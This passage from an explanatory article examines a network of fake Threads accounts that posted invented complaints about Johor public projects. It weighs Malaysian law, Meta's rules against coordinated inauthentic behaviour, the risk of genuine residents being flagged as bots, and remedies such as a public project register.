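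Under this test, the falsity of the Johor posts would be the easiest part to prove, since whoever invented a company called Snoring Doughnut Dragon presumably knew it had no project. It would be much harder to prove that the operator meant to distress anyone. A vendor testing its software or someone preparing accounts for sale would not care how Onn Hafiz felt. A political client would want to damage the government's reputation, which isn't quite the same as wanting to distress a person. Prosecutors would have a better case if the accounts had tagged him repeatedly, since that could look like harassment.

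The Federal Court listed the deliberate spread of false information as an example of grossly offensive communication. But according to LHAG, such communication must also be intended to cause annoyance, distress or anxiety. Section 233 may therefore not cover an invented complaint if the operator had no particular victim in mind. To establish the operator's intent, investigators would have to identify the operator and then obtain their messages or instructions.

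The authorities do use the section against false claims about public matters when they can find the people responsible. In April 2026 the MCMC announced the outcome of its investigation into false posts about fuel price rises. The Attorney General's Chambers decided to prosecute one case, sent warning letters in four and offered to settle five for RM25,000 each, according to Newswav's *One to be charged, five receive compounds*. Each settlement is only 5% of the maximum fine, but still a large sum for most Malaysians.

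Someone who ran the Johor accounts from another country would be harder to punish. The Communications and Multimedia Act applies outside Malaysia, but its wording on people abroad mainly covers licensees and companies that provide services in the country. The police could ask the United States for Meta's records under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, but American officials might hesitate because the First Amendment protects much false political speech.

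### Duties on platforms

The Online Safety Act came into force on 1 January 2026. It requires licensed platforms to publish a safety plan, reduce users' exposure to harmful content and let users report it. Platforms must also block access to child sexual abuse material and financial fraud, which the Act treats as priorities.

False statements are not among the Act's nine kinds of harmful content. The MCMC could try to classify the Johor posts as content that promotes hostility among the public or disturbs public tranquillity, but 200 complaints about buildings that don't exist would be a weak example of either. The Act is therefore likely to help more against another TikTok scam than against a network like this one.

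It's also unclear whether these duties apply to Threads. Platforms originally had to apply for a licence, and several were slow to do so. The 2025 amendments added section 46A, which allows the minister to dispense with the formalities of registration (Toh, Boo and Yee, 2025, *Malaysia Trends and Developments*). From January 2026 the government used it to treat large services as licensed whether or not they had applied. The services it named at the time included Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but not Threads. Threads may have reached 8 million Malaysian users since then, or the MCMC may regard it as part of Instagram. Otherwise, the MCMC would have to rely on its influence over Meta's other services.

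### Meta's own rules

Meta can act against the Johor accounts more easily than a prosecutor can, because its rules concern how accounts behave. It bans what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks use fake accounts to mislead people about who is speaking. To apply this rule, Meta can compare devices, email addresses and login records. It does not need to establish whether a bus station exists or whether the operator wanted to upset anyone, and it can remove an account wherever in the world the operator is.

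Threads, like Instagram, allows pseudonyms, although Facebook asks people to use the name they go by in everyday life. Meta's rules allow a resident to complain as "angrydriver_jb" but prohibit one operator from pretending to be 200 residents.

Meta removed 120 million fake accounts in five months, according to JawaPos' *Meta Kerahkan AI untuk Berburu Penipu Digital* (2026), an Indonesian report from June. That is about 800,000 a day, and at that rate Meta would remove 200 accounts in roughly 22 seconds. It could easily have removed the Johor network during routine work without anyone at the company noticing the connection with CNA's article.

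These totals are hard to interpret. Meta reported acting on about a billion fake accounts on Facebook alone in the first quarter of 2025, so the 120 million probably covers a narrower category, such as accounts connected with scams. A higher number can mean that Meta got better at finding fakes or that people made more of them. Neither figure shows how many fake accounts Meta missed, or how many it removed were posing as Malaysians.

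Meta's work with the Singapore police may be a better guide to what could work in Johor. In September, Meta said it had acted against 3.7 million scammers' accounts with help from the police, who worked with its investigators to trace whole groups of scammers (Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026)). CNA's list of nearly 200 accounts could be a starting point for a similar investigation. Meta could check whether the same devices had logged in to other accounts, possibly thousands, which neither CNA nor the Johor government could do.

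Meta would not have to publish that discovery. It chose to publish its findings when it named the Malaysian police in 2022, but it might reasonably decide that a smaller network with little reach did not justify a public report. Malaysians would then never learn whether someone in their own country had paid for the posts.

### Invented allegations and real critics

Onn Hafiz argues for official action because of how invented stories may affect the public. According to Astro Awani's Malay report, he warned that people might be using fake accounts *bagi menghasut rakyat*, "to incite the people". His concern has some merit. A resident who believes that the state has wasted RM300 million has good reason to be angry, and a later correction may never reach that person. Invented complaints also take up time that officials could spend on real ones.

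Fahmi has defended the law as narrower than its critics suggest, arguing that the change to "grossly offensive" made it clearer and prevented overly broad readings (Scoop's *CMA amendments bring stricter penalties but narrower interpretation on what’s offensive* (2025)). After the Quah judgment, he said the government planned no further changes to section 233, subject to more study of the court's recommendations (The Star's *No further changes to section 233 of CMA, says Fahmi* (2026)).

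Free-expression groups want the section repealed. ARTICLE 19's *Freedom of expression implications of the Federal Court decision* (2026) argues that words like "offensive" and "annoy" are too subjective for a criminal law, and that requiring intent does not fix this. The organisation lists recent uses of the section against satire, artistic expression, a book editor, organisers of LGBTQI+ events and young people campaigning about university admissions. It also argues that neither the MCMC nor the police are independent of the government, in law or in practice.

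Most of this criticism concerns offensive speech, whereas the Johor posts were objectionable because they were false. But officials could also dismiss a true complaint about the government by calling it false. In November, it took a foreign broadcaster to show that the state was right about the projects.

Quah's case also shows why a good judgment is not enough to protect people. Like the Johor accounts, she complained about public facilities, but her complaints were real. She was vindicated in the end, and the Federal Court's ruling should make it harder to convict the next person in her position. But the ruling came more than five years after her post, and a resident who hears about the case may well decide not to report a broken drain. The court has told the Attorney General to issue guidelines on when to bring charges, which could help if they discourage the police from opening weak cases.

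Some politicians have tried to hold both positions. Azalina Othman Said warned about AI bots in September but also asked for respect for factual criticism and fair enforcement of the law, The Straits Times reported. Mazrul reported that Amirudin Shari, the PKR vice-president, called for guidelines on the manipulation of public opinion. Their effect would depend largely on who wrote them, because a rule against "manipulation" could be as vague as the one against annoyance.

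Secrecy about removals makes the dispute worse. In August 2026 a Threads account called Makcik Rokiah ("Auntie Rokiah") became inaccessible after a post that allegedly mocked national assets used in the National Day celebrations. Johari (2026) reported in *Mana menghilang akaun Threads 'Makcik Rokiah'?* that people believed the post was the reason. The account's followers could not tell whether Meta had removed it under its own rules, the MCMC had asked Meta to remove it, or the owner had left.

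### How a real resident could look like a bot

Suppose a woman from Muar works in Singapore during the week, and the drain outside her parents' house keeps flooding. She joins Threads under a made-up username because she doesn't want an argument with the neighbours. She has no followers. Her only post tags the menteri besar, and she copies most of it from a message in the street's WhatsApp group.

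Her account now has nearly all the features that made the Johor accounts look suspicious, including an apparent location outside Malaysia. An automated system relying on these signs would probably rate her as suspicious, and a busy official might not look any further. The drain sets her apart, because a council worker could go and see it.

It therefore makes sense to check whether a complaint is true before checking the account that posted it. This would have worked well in November and is also fairer, since even a fake account may describe a real pothole. Checking the account becomes useful once officials have found that a complaint is false and want to know whether someone is producing many of them.

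A genuine complainant may find a mistake by Meta harder to correct than one by the menteri besar's office. If the office ignores her, she can try the council, but if Meta removes her account, she may struggle to get it back. In The Star's *What happened when Meta used AI to ban accounts* (2026), users said that Meta's AI had wrongly deleted their accounts and that they had to rely on AI again to resolve the problem. Someone with years of photographs on Instagram will probably persist with an appeal, but a person who joined Threads to write one post is likely to give up. That person's removal would then appear in Meta's statistics as a correct decision.

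Reporting her to the police would be the most serious mistake. Section 233 would not apply to her, because she believes what she wrote and wants the drain repaired, but the police might still take a statement or examine her phone before concluding this. Before the state government reports any accounts in bulk, someone should check that each complaint on the list is false.

### Possible remedies

A state could set up a complaint channel that asks residents to confirm a phone number or identity card. It could be modelled on SISPAA, Malaysia's online system for complaints about government agencies. This would make it harder for an operator abroad to file 200 complaints, and staff would have less need to search Threads for real ones.

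Such a channel would not have prevented the Johor posts, since anyone could still have published them on Threads. It could also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a contractor's employee who knows that a bridge has too little steel. The council can inspect a drain without knowing who reported it, so a better version would let people report faults anonymously and use verification only to send them updates.

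A public register of projects would address the deception more directly. It would list the location, cost, contractor and expected completion date of each public work above, say, RM1 million. In February, after the fake aid accounts appeared, Onn Hafiz told residents that genuine information about the payments came only from the state government's official channels (Bernama's *No Compromise for Scammers Who Impersonate As ADUNs* (2026)). Residents need an equally obvious place to check building projects. With a register, a reader could have disproved a post about Snoring Doughnut Dragon in less than a minute, without trusting either the menteri besar or CNA.

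The register would have to cover federal, state and council projects. If it left out federal ones, a true complaint about a federal hospital in Johor would look invented. The government would also control the entries, so an auditor should check them against payments. The next operator could still take a real project from the list and lie about its cost or quality. That would be harder to expose than the November posts, although the register would at least give the correct price and the name of a real company that could respond.

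Meta could also publish the posts it removes, or share them with researchers. Twitter used to release archives of posts from the influence operations it took down, and Silva and colleagues tested their detector on such data. An archive of the Johor posts would let researchers test the competing explanations of who ran the accounts.

Publishing an archive also carries risks. If Meta had removed the woman from Muar by mistake, the archive would label her a member of a covert network, and its text might include her parents' street. Meta could reduce this risk by replacing usernames with codes, waiting until the appeal period ended and giving the full data only to approved researchers. Operators might learn from an archive which habits had exposed them, but in this case they could learn most of that from the news.

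Each entry should also record whether a government asked for the removal. If the authorities used the fake network as an excuse to remove real complaints too, researchers could find those complaints in the archive and check them against the project register.
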